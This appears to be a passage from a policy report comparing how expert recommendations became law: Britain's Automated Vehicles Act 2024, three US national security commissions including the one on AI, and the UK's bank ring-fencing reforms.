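Britain has no law on frontier models, but it has one on another kind of AI system, the self-driving vehicle. Two expert bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (together, "the Commissions"), recommended a new Act in January 2022. The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024 and includes nearly all the main features of their scheme. Two and a half years later, however, ministers have brought only a small part of the Act into force, and companies cannot yet apply for the authorisation at the centre of the scheme.

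### Three consultations and a report

Parliament set up both Commissions in 1965 to promote law reform. They reach their own conclusions, but the government chose the subject of this review. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a UK government unit, commissioned it in 2018, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Automated vehicles*. When the report came out, transport minister Trudy Harrison said her department had funded "this independent report", according to Highways News' *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022).

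The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission published consultation papers in November 2018, October 2019 and December 2020. They received 404 written responses, which they put online, and held more than 350 meetings. Their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), makes 75 recommendations. Unlike some other Law Commission reports, it has no draft bill, so officials still had to turn the recommendations into drafting instructions.

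### The recommended scheme

Road law holds a human driver responsible for how a vehicle moves, which stops making sense once the vehicle can drive itself. The Commissions also cited research showing that people are bad at supervising a task they are not doing. They therefore wanted the law to distinguish clearly between systems that help a driver and systems that replace one.

A company would first get its vehicle through the ordinary technical approval process, then ask a government authority to authorise each self-driving feature. The authority would have to be satisfied that the feature could drive safely and legally even if nobody was watching the road. The company would also need a good reputation and enough money to organise a recall. It would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, signed by a named senior person. The company would remain answerable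 for the vehicle's driving throughout its life.

Suppose a speed camera catches a car doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone. Under the Commissions' scheme, the car's keeper would tell the police that the self-driving system was on, and the police would pass the case to a regulator. The regulator would ask the company why the car was speeding, and could then warn or fine the company, order it to fix the fault or, in an extreme case, suspend the authorisation. Nobody could prosecute the person in the driving seat, whom the Commissions call the "user-in-charge". That person would still have to be fit to drive, in case the car signalled them to take over, and would remain responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seatbelts.

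The Commissions wanted companies to be open about mistakes, so they reserved criminal penalties mainly for hiding them. A company that gave the regulator false safety information, or withheld it, would commit an offence, and so would senior managers who agreed to it or deliberately ignored it. The offence would be more serious if the concealed problem led to a death or serious injury. California's SB 53, by comparison, punishes false statements about catastrophic risk with a civil penalty.

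### How much of it Parliament enacted

UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) follows this design closely.

| Subject | Recommended in 2022 | In the Act | Started? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | An authority tests each self-driving feature | Much the same test; the transport secretary authorises single vehicles or whole types | No |
| Company answerable for the driving | Fines, orders, suspension | The same main sanctions | No |
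| Person in the driving seat | Immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives | The same, but an accused who relies on the immunity has to prove certain facts | No |
| Vehicles with no driver | A licensed operator must oversee them | Ministers may create the licensing scheme by regulations | No |
| False safety information | A crime for companies and some managers | The same in substance | No |
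| Investigating incidents | An independent unit for serious or complex collisions | Inspectors whom the transport secretary appoints, and who do not assign blame | No |
| Marketing | Five terms, such as "driverless", for authorised vehicles only; no confusing claims | Ministers choose the terms; no confusing claims | Power to choose the terms only, January 2026 |
| Taxi and bus services with no driver | Interim permits, with local consent | Permits, with local consent | Mostly, May 2026 |
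| Tampering with sensors or software | Extend the existing offence | The same | Yes, January 2026 |
| Panel on access for disabled people | Required by statute | None | – |

The Commissions' recommendation listed the restricted marketing terms, so a seller who described an ordinary car as "self-driving" would have broken the law as soon as the offence took effect. Under the Act, the ban also requires regulations that list the terms.

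The Act narrowed the Commissions' proposals more clearly by dropping the accessibility panel. The Commissions wanted a panel that included representatives of disabled and older people to advise on every permit before ministers granted it. The Act instead requires ministers to consider whether a service will improve understanding of how to serve these passengers. Labour's amendments on consulting disabled people failed in the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] Debate*, a copy of the official record. *Amendment 8* records that Holmes, a peer who tried to strengthen the bill on accessibility, called the situation "desperately disappointing" before withdrawing the amendment.

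Some recommendations were never meant for this Act. For example, the Commissions asked the government to review product liability law as a whole, because they thought separate rules for vehicles would be a mistake.

### From "acceptably safe" to "careful and competent"

The hardest part of the review was deciding how safely a vehicle must drive before the law lets its occupants stop watching. The Commissions asked the public to choose between three standards:

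- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

A safety standard based on the average driver can be much lower than one based on careful drivers, because the average includes people who drive drunk or recklessly. Suppose that 1,000 drivers injure 100 people a year, and that the worst 100 drivers cause 40 of those injuries. The average driver injures 0.1 people a year, while the other 900 drivers injure about 0.067 each. A vehicle that injures 0.08 people a year would be safer than the average driver but not as safe as the careful ones.

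Of the 89 people and organisations that answered, 24 preferred the average driver as the benchmark, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five the driver who is not at fault. The other 38 suggested changes to these standards or proposed something else. Several developers argued that a high initial standard would delay vehicles that could already save lives. Others said that the public would not accept a machine that drove like a bad human driver, and that a fleet that was safer overall might still put cyclists and pedestrians at more risk. Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, thought all three standards were too low.

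The Commissions declined to choose a safety standard because they thought politicians should decide which risks the public should accept. They recommended that the Act require the transport secretary to publish a measurable standard, including a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain. Regulators would have to "have regard" to the standard, so they could depart from it only for compelling reasons. At a minimum, consultees wanted automated driving to cause fewer deaths and injuries overall than human driving.

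The Law Commissions insisted on measuring safety although they knew it would be difficult. They cited a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it caused 20% fewer deaths than average American drivers. No company could do that before launch. The standard would therefore set expectations beforehand, but vehicles could be tested against it only once they were on the road and a regulator was collecting data.

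When the bill reached the Lords in November 2023, clause 1 required a vehicle to travel to an "acceptably safe standard", and clause 2 required ministers to issue a statement of safety principles. The government had already said that it wanted these vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, an ambition the House of Commons Transport Committee had criticised as "too weak and too vague", according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2024). The bill did not mention that ambition.

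UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* records the first attempt to put this standard in the bill. Lord Liddle, a Labour peer, proposed replacing "acceptably safe standard" in clause 1 with a reference to "a careful and competent human driver". The government's own amendment, in UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Amendments to be moved on Report*, came at the next stage and became law. It changed clause 2 to require ministers to aim in their statement for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

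The wording of clause 1 did not change. Careful and competent driving is therefore the target for a ministerial document that guides decisions, whereas Lord Liddle wanted it to be part of the test each vehicle must pass. Even so, Parliament wrote a more demanding standard into law than the minimum the Commissions had described. The Commissions only consulted on the three standards, although the law firm Pinsent Masons says they "recommended" them.

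The Act's "competent and careful" standard is harder to measure than the Commissions wanted. Official statistics count the injuries that all drivers cause, without separating out those caused by careful drivers. One insurers' association had told the Commissions that the phrase would need a clear, quantifiable definition. Ministers can supply one in their statement. The Act also requires them to aim for better road safety overall, which is easier to check. If they don't define the phrase, a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a vehicle meets the standard and have no agreed way to settle it.

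### What ministers still have to decide

Much of the Act gives ministers powers to make rules later. They have yet to settle most of the following:

- how a company applies for authorisation, and what reputation and finances it needs;
- how the licensing of operators will work;
- what data vehicles must record, and who may see it;
- how large the fines can be;
- which words sellers may use only for authorised vehicles;
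- how older traffic laws apply, with a power to amend earlier Acts of Parliament.

Leaving these matters to ministers is in itself consistent with the Commissions' advice. They had asked for powers to set the application process, the financial requirements and the maximum fines by regulations, because the technology was changing quickly. They were more specific about data, recommending that companies keep basic records for 39 months so that the evidence would outlast the usual three-year limit on injury claims.

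The UK Parliament let the transport secretary decide when almost all of the Act starts and set different dates for different areas. Parliament set no deadline, and progress has been slow. The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the regulations on 4 December 2025, more than 18 months after Royal Assent, and closed it on 5 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. The government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*. That would be about nine years after it commissioned the Law Commissions' review.

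### What has started, and the pilots

On 1 January 2026, the first commencement regulations brought the tampering offence fully into force. For the marketing section and some of the permit sections, they brought in only the power to make regulations (Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). The second set brought most of the passenger permit scheme into force on 15 May, but not the section on civil sanctions for breaking the scheme's rules (Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*).

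A week later the government invited companies to apply to run pilot driverless taxi and bus services. To run a driverless taxi in London, a company needs three approvals. First, the vehicle must be on a list under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The company then needs a special order exempting the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended with its engine running. Applicants for the order must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, so officials already use that standard even though the new Act's authorisation scheme has not started. Finally, the company needs a passenger permit, which requires Transport for London's consent.

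The government's pilots depart from the Commissions' advice by allowing vehicles to run with nobody at the controls before the authorisation scheme exists. The Commissions had expected most permit holders to use vehicles that were already authorised. They accepted that trials might carry passengers earlier, but said that a safety driver would then be required. The checks for the special order replace part of what authorisation would do, but companies in the pilots do not face the new offences for hiding safety information, because ministers have not brought them into force.

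The Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) said that passengers might be able to book journeys by the end of the year. But London's first robotaxi service, which runs on the Uber app with technology from the British developer Wayve, launched with a person in the driving seat. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver, and that nobody was using the new permit route in early September. According to Mondaq, Transport for London's commissioner, Andy Lord, had said that no self-driving vehicle then operating in the UK met London's requirements.

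### Why the scheme got so far

Law Commission reports do not always become law. It helped that the department responsible for taking this bill through Parliament had paid for the advice. In August 2022 the department committed to a legal framework based on the recommendations (SCL's *Automated Vehicles Bill receives first reading in UK parliament* (2023)). The legislation was still delayed because the department had planned to include the measures in a wider Transport Bill, which the government paused, according to Kennedys' *Automated Vehicles Act* (2023). The separate bill received Royal Assent two days before the prime minister called a general election, so a short delay could have prevented it from passing.

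The long consultation improved the scheme and probably reduced later opposition. Developers had complained that the first definition of a senior manager would expose directors who knew little about safety to liability but leave out the engineers who knew most, and the Commissions rewrote it. But consultation alone doesn't explain much about why the scheme became law. Brazil's jurists also heard from dozens of specialists, and their bill is still in Congress.

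The industry's wishes probably mattered more. A carmaker gains little from a self-driving feature if the person in the driving seat remains legally responsible for everything it does, and the Commissions warned that legal uncertainty might deter companies from offering driverless passenger services. Companies therefore needed a new law before they could sell what they were developing. Wayve told the Commissions that it wanted a national approval route because relying on international rules alone would slow early launches. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, can already release their models in Britain, so a bill could only add to their duties.

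The parties disagreed little over the bill. It passed "relatively uncontroversially", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024), although one amendment in the Lords failed by only 204 votes to 200 (UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill undergoes further Lords scrutiny* (2024)). A Conservative government passed the Act, and a Labour government has been bringing it into force.

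The bill was also easier to agree on because it postponed many decisions. Peers and MPs did not have to vote on how many injuries are acceptable, how large the fines should be or what data a company must give insurers. Some of the disagreements are now appearing elsewhere. In October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* examined how the city should decide whether to consent to these services. Its subjects include road danger, congestion, disabled passengers and taxi drivers' jobs.

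## Three US commissions on terrorism, cyber security and AI

Britain's two Law Commissions are permanent, but the US Congress usually creates a commission for a single problem and lets it close once it has reported. Three of these commissions advised on national security between 2002 and 2021, and parts of their advice became law within months. Congress readily created offices, spent money and ordered studies, but was much less willing to take power from existing departments, reorganise its own committees or put legal duties on companies.

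| | 9/11 Commission | Cyberspace Solarium Commission | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 2002 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Task | Explain the attacks of 11 September 2001 and recommend reforms | Agree a strategy against serious cyberattacks | Advise on advancing AI for national security |
| Members | Ten, none of them a serving official | Fourteen, including four legislators and four executive officials | Fifteen, none of them a legislator |
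| Draft clauses | None in the report | 54, written by staff | Published with the final report |
| What carried the advice | Acts of 2004 and 2007 | Mainly the yearly defence authorisation act | Defence authorisation acts and a 2022 law on semiconductors and science |
| Main loss | The intelligence director's control of budgets | Company liability and new committees | Most of the extra research money |

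### The 9/11 Commission and the intelligence director

Congress set up the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, known as the 9/11 Commission, in November 2002. It had five Republican and five Democratic members, and the law barred anyone then serving in government from joining. Thomas Kean, a former governor of New Jersey, chaired it. In July 2004, the members unanimously agreed on a report with 41 recommendations.

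The best known of these concerned the leadership of American intelligence. Fifteen agencies did intelligence work, and the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) nominally led them all. But most of the money went through the Defense Department, which controlled the agencies that intercept communications and run spy satellites. In December 1998 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told his colleagues in a memo that they were at war with al-Qaeda and should spare no resources. The commission found that the memo had little effect.

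It therefore proposed a National Intelligence Director in the president's office. Congress would give the director the intelligence budget directly, and the director would divide it among the agencies, move money between them and approve the candidates to run them.

The report contained no draft clauses, but the Senate quickly voted 96 to 2 for a bill that followed it closely. Resistance came from the House, where Duncan Hunter, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, argued that soldiers in combat depend on satellites and intercepted messages, and that a director outside the Pentagon might serve other users first. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, backed him on the budget. In November 2004 Hunter and another committee chairman, who wanted stricter immigration rules, held up a compromise that President Bush supported.

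Section 1018 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 ended the deadlock. It requires the president to issue guidelines so that the director's powers work in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of the heads of departments. The section leaves the director's powers in place but attaches this condition to all of them, so a defence secretary who dislikes an instruction can argue that it interferes with his statutory job. Under a presidential order amended in 2008, he can take the complaint to the director, the National Security Council or the president. The director therefore wins a serious dispute only with the president's support, which gives the post less independent authority than the commission wanted.

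Hunter's concern about soldiers was reasonable, but it justified a rule giving commanders priority in wartime. Section 1018 protects every department on every subject.

Other clauses limited the director's power over the budget. The director draws up the combined national intelligence budget, but the money for the Pentagon's agencies still passes through the Pentagon. Without the department head's consent, the amount the director moves out of an agency in a year must be below both $150 million and 5% of the agency's national intelligence money. For an agency with $2 billion, the limit is $100 million. The director cannot use a transfer to end a programme for buying equipment, such as a costly satellite project. The Act also placed the director outside the Executive Office of the President.

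Congress created both the post and the National Counterterrorism Center, as the commission had proposed, and Bush signed the Act less than five months after the report.

### The 2007 Act and Congress's own committees

The 9/11 Commission closed in August 2004, but its members kept working together in a private group. In December 2005 they graded the government on all 41 recommendations, giving it five Fs and twelve Ds. Democrats promised in the 2006 election to carry out the remaining recommendations. After they won both chambers, Congress passed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007.

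The 2007 Act restored several measures that the first Act had weakened or left out. It required the government to publish the total of the national intelligence budget, and it turned a civil liberties board inside the White House into an independent agency. The board then had no full-time chair until 2013. The commission had wanted Congress to base security grants strictly on risk, but the Act only lowered the share guaranteed to each state.

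In one requirement, Congress went well beyond the commission's advice: the Act ordered the scanning of every US-bound shipping container at its foreign port by July 2012. The Department of Homeland Security has repeatedly postponed this, using a power in the Act to grant extensions. A law that is stricter than the expert advice can therefore have less effect if nobody can carry it out.

The commission had called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and counted 88 committees and subcommittees that claimed some authority over Homeland Security. It recommended either one joint committee on intelligence or a single committee in each chamber with power over both policy and money, and one main committee in each chamber for homeland security. Both chambers now have a homeland security committee, but other committees kept authority over much of the subject, and neither chamber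 gave its intelligence committee the power to appropriate money.

The Solarium commission later gave similar advice on cyber security, recommending a single select committee in each chamber. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) found that Congress had "no appetite" for this. Each chamber makes its own rules, so a president cannot force the change, and the members who would have to approve it include the committee chairs who stand to lose from it.

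### Legislators among the experts

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defence authorisation act passed in August 2018. The name comes from a group that President Eisenhower convened in 1953 to compare strategies against the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) lists the commission's members as four sitting members of Congress (one from each party in each chamber), four executive branch officials and six people chosen by congressional leaders. The commission's co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that this mixture was unique.

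By the usual tests, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission was less independent than the 9/11 Commission, because serving politicians and officials were advising their own institutions. Its executive director, Mark Montgomery, said that Senator John McCain had deliberately put legislators on the commission and had written its mandate to favour action, according to R Street, a Washington think tank.

The commission published its report in March 2020 with 82 recommendations, nearly 50 of which might need legislation. Montgomery had already told Baksh (2020), in *Coming Cyber Commission Report Loaded with 75 Ways to Improve Security*, that his staff were writing bill text for the four legislators to take to their own committees. The staff published 54 draft proposals after the report. In the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals*, Montgomery's covering letter says the commissioners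 neither edited nor approved the text, but the press release says it represents their consensus.

Brazil's jurists had also handed over complete clauses, but unlike the Solarium's legislators, they could not vote on their bill or propose amendments. Members of both chambers used the Solarium's drafts at each stage of the next defence bill, from the first committee text to amendments on the floor. CSC 2.0's *Model Legislative Text*, published by the commission's successor project, still offers wording for proposals that Congress has not passed.

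### What the defence act carried

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the armed forces, and Congress has passed one every year for decades, so legislators attach measures to it that might never get a vote alone. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) counted 27 provisions in the act for the 2021 financial year that drew on 25 of its recommendations, including one for a National Cyber Director in the White House, whom the Senate must confirm. President Trump vetoed the act for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him on New Year's Day.

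Of the 27 provisions it describes, eleven order a study, review or report, and four more order a plan or strategy. The commission had asked for some of these, including assessments of the cyber forces and of a possible military cyber reserve. In other cases Congress replaced a proposed duty with a study. The commission had asked it to require defence contractors to join a programme for sharing threat intelligence, and to require searches for intruders on their networks. Congress instead told the Defense Department to assess whether such programmes would be feasible.

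Congress also passed several proposals intact. One gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence, the power to issue administrative subpoenas. These are demands for information that don't need a judge's approval. According to Ma, CISA has used this power to contact more than 3,000 organisations about industrial control devices exposed to the internet.

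The same act extended the commission until late December 2021 and required it to report every year on the status of its recommendations. Unlike Brazil's commission, it could therefore keep arguing for them while legislators were still deciding.

### Counting implementation

The commission's successor, CSC 2.0, has continued the yearly reports. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, leads the project, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. CSC 2.0 campaigns for the recommendations that it counts, although that did not stop it reporting a sharp fall in 2025. Ma's percentages work out at these numbers for the original 82 recommendations:

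| Year | Implemented | Nearly or partly implemented | On track | Little progress or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 36 | 17 |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 8 |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 14 | 11 |

Congress had repealed little. Ma mainly blames staff and budget cuts, vacant posts and the end of programmes that earlier administrations had set up. Congress had written the State Department's cyber bureau into law, for example, but Ma downgraded that recommendation to partly implemented because the ambassador's post was empty and cuts threatened the bureau's work.

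The Solarium commission had also asked Congress to give a statutory basis to a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats. The Biden administration re-established the centre within the office of the Director of National Intelligence, a post created on the 9/11 Commission's advice. In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was closing the centre.

The post of National Cyber Director still exists but, like that of the intelligence director, has weak authority over budgets. The cyber director's office can review what agencies plan to spend on cyber security but cannot shift money between them, and Ma calls for the president to strengthen that authority.

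Before 2025, the table probably made the commission look more successful than it was. A recommendation counts as implemented once Congress has passed it, the president has issued an order or the government has taken some other "definitive action", even if the resulting duty has not yet taken effect. This matters most for the law on reporting cyber incidents.

### Incident reporting

In its March 2020 report, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission said the government lacked the means to collect reliable information on cyberattacks. It wanted Congress to let the Homeland Security and Justice departments require reports from operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telephone companies. The departments would work out with industry who had to report and what counted as an incident. Regulators would not be allowed to use the reports to punish a company, but could still act on violations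 they discovered by other means.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, ten months after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies on the East Coast. The Act kept the protection against punishment. It put CISA, part of Homeland Security, in charge of the rules and gave the Justice Department only a right to be consulted. Justice officials complained that this sidelined the FBI. The Act set reporting deadlines of 72 hours for a serious incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. CISA can issue subpoenas to companies that fail to report, and the government can go to court, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

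None of these duties binds anyone until CISA issues a final rule. It proposed one in April 2024 and had 18 months to finish it. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and set a target of May 2026, citing the number of comments and a wish to simplify the rule. A gap in the department's funding then delayed public meetings until June, when more than 1,200 people took part, and the target moved to September.

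CISA missed that too, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 11 November, and nobody outside government knew its final contents or starting date, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after the Act. Ma's report still counts the recommendation as fully implemented.

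Much of the delay has arisen because Congress left open who must report what. The proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies and some legislators complained about its scope, cost and overlap with other federal reporting rules. The complaint about overlap was fair, since a bank or defence contractor may already report the same attack to another agency on a different timetable.

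California avoided this problem by defining a critical safety incident in SB 53 itself, so developers had to start reporting three months after the governor signed the bill. But the state thinks that definition didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and only the legislature can change it. Congress could have combined the two methods by writing a basic duty into the Act that applied from a fixed date until CISA replaced it.

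The federal rule, like Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would put the duty on the organisation under attack, not on a developer whose AI agents had attacked it.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The defence act that created the Solarium commission also created the National Security Commission on AI. Its task was to consider how the United States should advance AI to meet its security and defence needs, so its job included promoting the technology. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the Defense and Commerce departments chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and other members held senior posts at Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They knew the technology well, but their employers could expect to gain from more government spending on AI.

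The AI commission sent Congress proposals while it was still working, and the defence act for 2021 included some of them before the final report appeared in March 2021. For example, the commission had proposed a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. Congress first set up a task force to plan it, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024.

The advice on money and organisation had mixed results. The commission wanted heavy public investment in making advanced chips, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for manufacturing and research. A worldwide chip shortage and competition among states for factories also helped the law pass, so the commission was only partly responsible. It proposed a new National Technology Foundation, but the Act instead created a technology directorate within the existing National Science Foundation.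 It also asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but Congress fell far short of that.

The AI commission wanted agencies to test AI systems throughout their use, assess the risks to the public and put a senior official in charge of responsible AI. Congress mostly responded by requiring agencies to write guidance. The defence act for 2021 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to produce a framework for managing AI risks, which the institute published in 2023 for voluntary use. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in December 2022 as part of another defence act, required the White House budget office to "consider" the commission's recommended practices when it wrote rules for agencies.

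In 2024, the budget office issued binding instructions that required agencies to test AI systems that affected people's rights or safety, and assess their impact, before using them. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in 2025 with its own version, which kept some of the same checks. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Defense Department also adopted the commission's advice that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

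The advice on safe use generally took a weaker legal form than the advice on chips, and a later president can change the resulting policies without Congress. This does not prove that legislators cared less about safe use. A factory subsidy needs an appropriation, while an agency can change how it tests its own software by instruction, and detailed testing methods would become outdated in a statute. Congress's choice of wording is more telling. It could have required agencies to follow the recommended practices and left the methods to officials, but it used the word "consider" instead.

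### Duties on government and duties on companies

These commissions are an imperfect guide to AI safety law because most of their advice was for the government itself. Congress can create a cyber director by passing a law and funding the post. Government departments may resist such changes, as the Pentagon did in 2004, but they cannot challenge the law on free speech grounds or threaten to move abroad. Reports on AI safety mainly recommend duties for private developers, which can do both.

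The closest precedents for AI safety law are the few Solarium recommendations that would have bound companies. The commission wanted firms that assemble finished software and hardware products to be liable for security flaws, but Congress has not passed such a law. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal contractors to submit evidence that they had developed their software securely, and President Trump removed that requirement five months later. The commission also proposed a national data protection law and a national duty to tell people about data breaches, and neither exists. Congress did pass an incident reporting law, but no rule implementing it is in force.

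Public companies must now disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. The cyber security commission had asked Congress to amend the law on company accounts, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, imposed the requirement using powers it already had. No federal agency has comparable power over the safety of AI models in general, so most AI safety proposals cannot become binding this way.

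The 9/11 Commission also worked in unusual conditions. The attacks had killed almost 3,000 people, victims' families lobbied Congress in person, and the report appeared a few months before a presidential election. No comparable disaster preceded the Solarium, which relied instead on having legislators as members and on the defence act, a bill that had to pass. Sponsors of AI safety bills could use the defence act too, but its negotiators come mainly from the armed services committees. Other committees oversee most rules for private developers, and their chairs can object to losing control of those rules.

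## British inquiries into banks, Grenfell Tower and Hillsborough

American commissions reported to Congress, which could write their advice into a bill. In Britain, ministers and their officials first decide how to respond. After the banking crisis, the Grenfell Tower fire and the Hillsborough disaster, they initially offered less than they had been asked for, then conceded some of the rest after pressure from Parliament or campaigners, or after a change of government.

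| | Banks | Grenfell Tower | Hillsborough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the advice | A five-member commission that the chancellor chose | A public inquiry under a retired judge | A bishop's review, and lawyers for the families |
| The advice | Separate high-street banking from trading, with more capital in the largest banks | An evacuation plan for every resident who cannot escape unaided | A legal duty on officials to be open with investigators |
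| Main official objections | Burden on low-risk lenders, international standards | Practicality, cost, safety | Overlap with existing duties, then national security |
| Position in late 2026 | In force since 2019, and ministers are relaxing it | Weaker rules in force since April | Bill in the House of Lords |

### The ring-fence and the leverage ratio

In 2008 the British government rescued several banks, partly because their collapse would have left ordinary customers unable to access their deposits or make payments. Chancellor George Osborne set up the Independent Commission on Banking in 2010 under Sir John Vickers, a former chief economist of the Bank of England. Two of the other four members had held senior posts in large banks. The commission reported in September 2011.

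Its main proposal was a ring-fence. A banking group would put its high-street business, such as deposits and overdrafts, in a separate company with its own capital and board, and that company could not trade on financial markets. If the group's traders made large losses, the trading arm could fail while customers kept using their accounts.

The commission also wanted a stricter leverage ratio for the largest ring-fenced banks. This ratio compares the capital that can absorb a bank's losses with its total assets, however safe the assets seem. Ordinary capital rules weight each asset by risk, so a bank that underestimates its risks holds too little capital, and the leverage ratio limits the damage from that mistake. The international minimum was 3%, and the commission proposed 4.06%. A bank with £1 trillion of assets would have needed £40.6 billion of capital instead of £30 billion. The commission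 chose 4.06% to raise the leverage ratio in proportion to the risk-based requirement, which it wanted to increase from 8.5% to 11.5% for these banks (3% × 11.5 ÷ 8.5 = 4.06%).

In a white paper of June 2012, the Treasury accepted the ring-fence but rejected the higher leverage ratio. It argued that the ratio should be a backstop to the risk-based rules, and that at 4.06% it would become the main constraint on some low-risk lenders. For example, a bank might have £100 billion of loans that the rules treat as £30 billion after weighting for risk. The 11.5% risk-based requirement would be £3.45 billion of capital, more than the £3 billion required by a 3% leverage ratio, so the risk-based rule would set the bank's minimum capital. A 4.06% leverage ratio would require £4.06 billion, so it would set the minimum instead.

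The objection's arithmetic is correct, but its conclusion depends on the risk weights being right. Northern Rock, the first British bank to suffer a run in the crisis, was mainly a mortgage lender whose assets looked safe under the rules.

Officials made other changes that are easier to defend. They exempted banks with less than £25 billion of the deposits that the ring-fence protects, since the failure of a small bank rarely threatens the whole system. They also let ring-fenced banks sell simple products that protect small businesses against changes in interest rates or exchange rates.

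### How Parliament strengthened the banking bill

The government published a draft of its bill and sent it to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers set up after banks were caught rigging a key interest rate. Its chairman, the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie, was not a minister and did not defer to the Treasury. In December 2012 the committee warned that banks would test the ring-fence for weak points, and proposed to "electrify" it by letting the authorities split up any bank that tried to get round it.

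Osborne accepted this for individual banks in February 2013. He refused a second power, to separate the whole industry, because he thought so large a change should require another Act of Parliament. The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 therefore lets the regulator break up a group, but only with the Treasury's consent and after a series of formal notices. The committee also secured tougher rules on senior bankers' responsibilities and a new crime of reckless misconduct that causes a bank to fail, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

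The committee did not get the 4.06% leverage ratio it argued for, but a regulator later adopted much of its reasoning. In 2014 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee kept the minimum leverage ratio at 3% and added a leverage buffer for the biggest banks, equal to 35% of their extra risk-based buffer. A ring-fenced bank with the largest possible extra buffer, 3%, would have had to meet a ratio of 4.05%. When the ring-fence started in January 2019, the regulator set the extra buffers below that maximum.

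The banking case is the best documented of the three. The commission's report, the Treasury's replies, the draft bill and the committee's evidence are all public, so anyone can trace a recommendation to a clause in the bill and read the reason for each main change. The documents don't show how much the banks' private lobbying shaped the Treasury's view. The banks wanted a lower ratio and got one, but the Treasury had a technical argument of its own.

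### Relaxing the ring-fence

The 2013 Act left much of the detail to ministers, including which banks the ring-fence covers and what those banks may do. Later ministers could therefore loosen the ring-fence without a new Act, and in 2025 they raised the deposit threshold below which banks are exempt from £25 billion to £35 billion.

A larger package followed in 2026. Mondaq's *Mansion House 2026 Speech* (2026) describes a "growth allowance" that would let ring-fenced banks do otherwise forbidden business worth up to 10% of their risk-weighted loans and similar assets. The banks could also offer more products and deal with more kinds of customer. The Treasury consulted on these measures until 8 September, and a Financial Services and Markets Bill, introduced in the Lords in May, contains other parts of the package.

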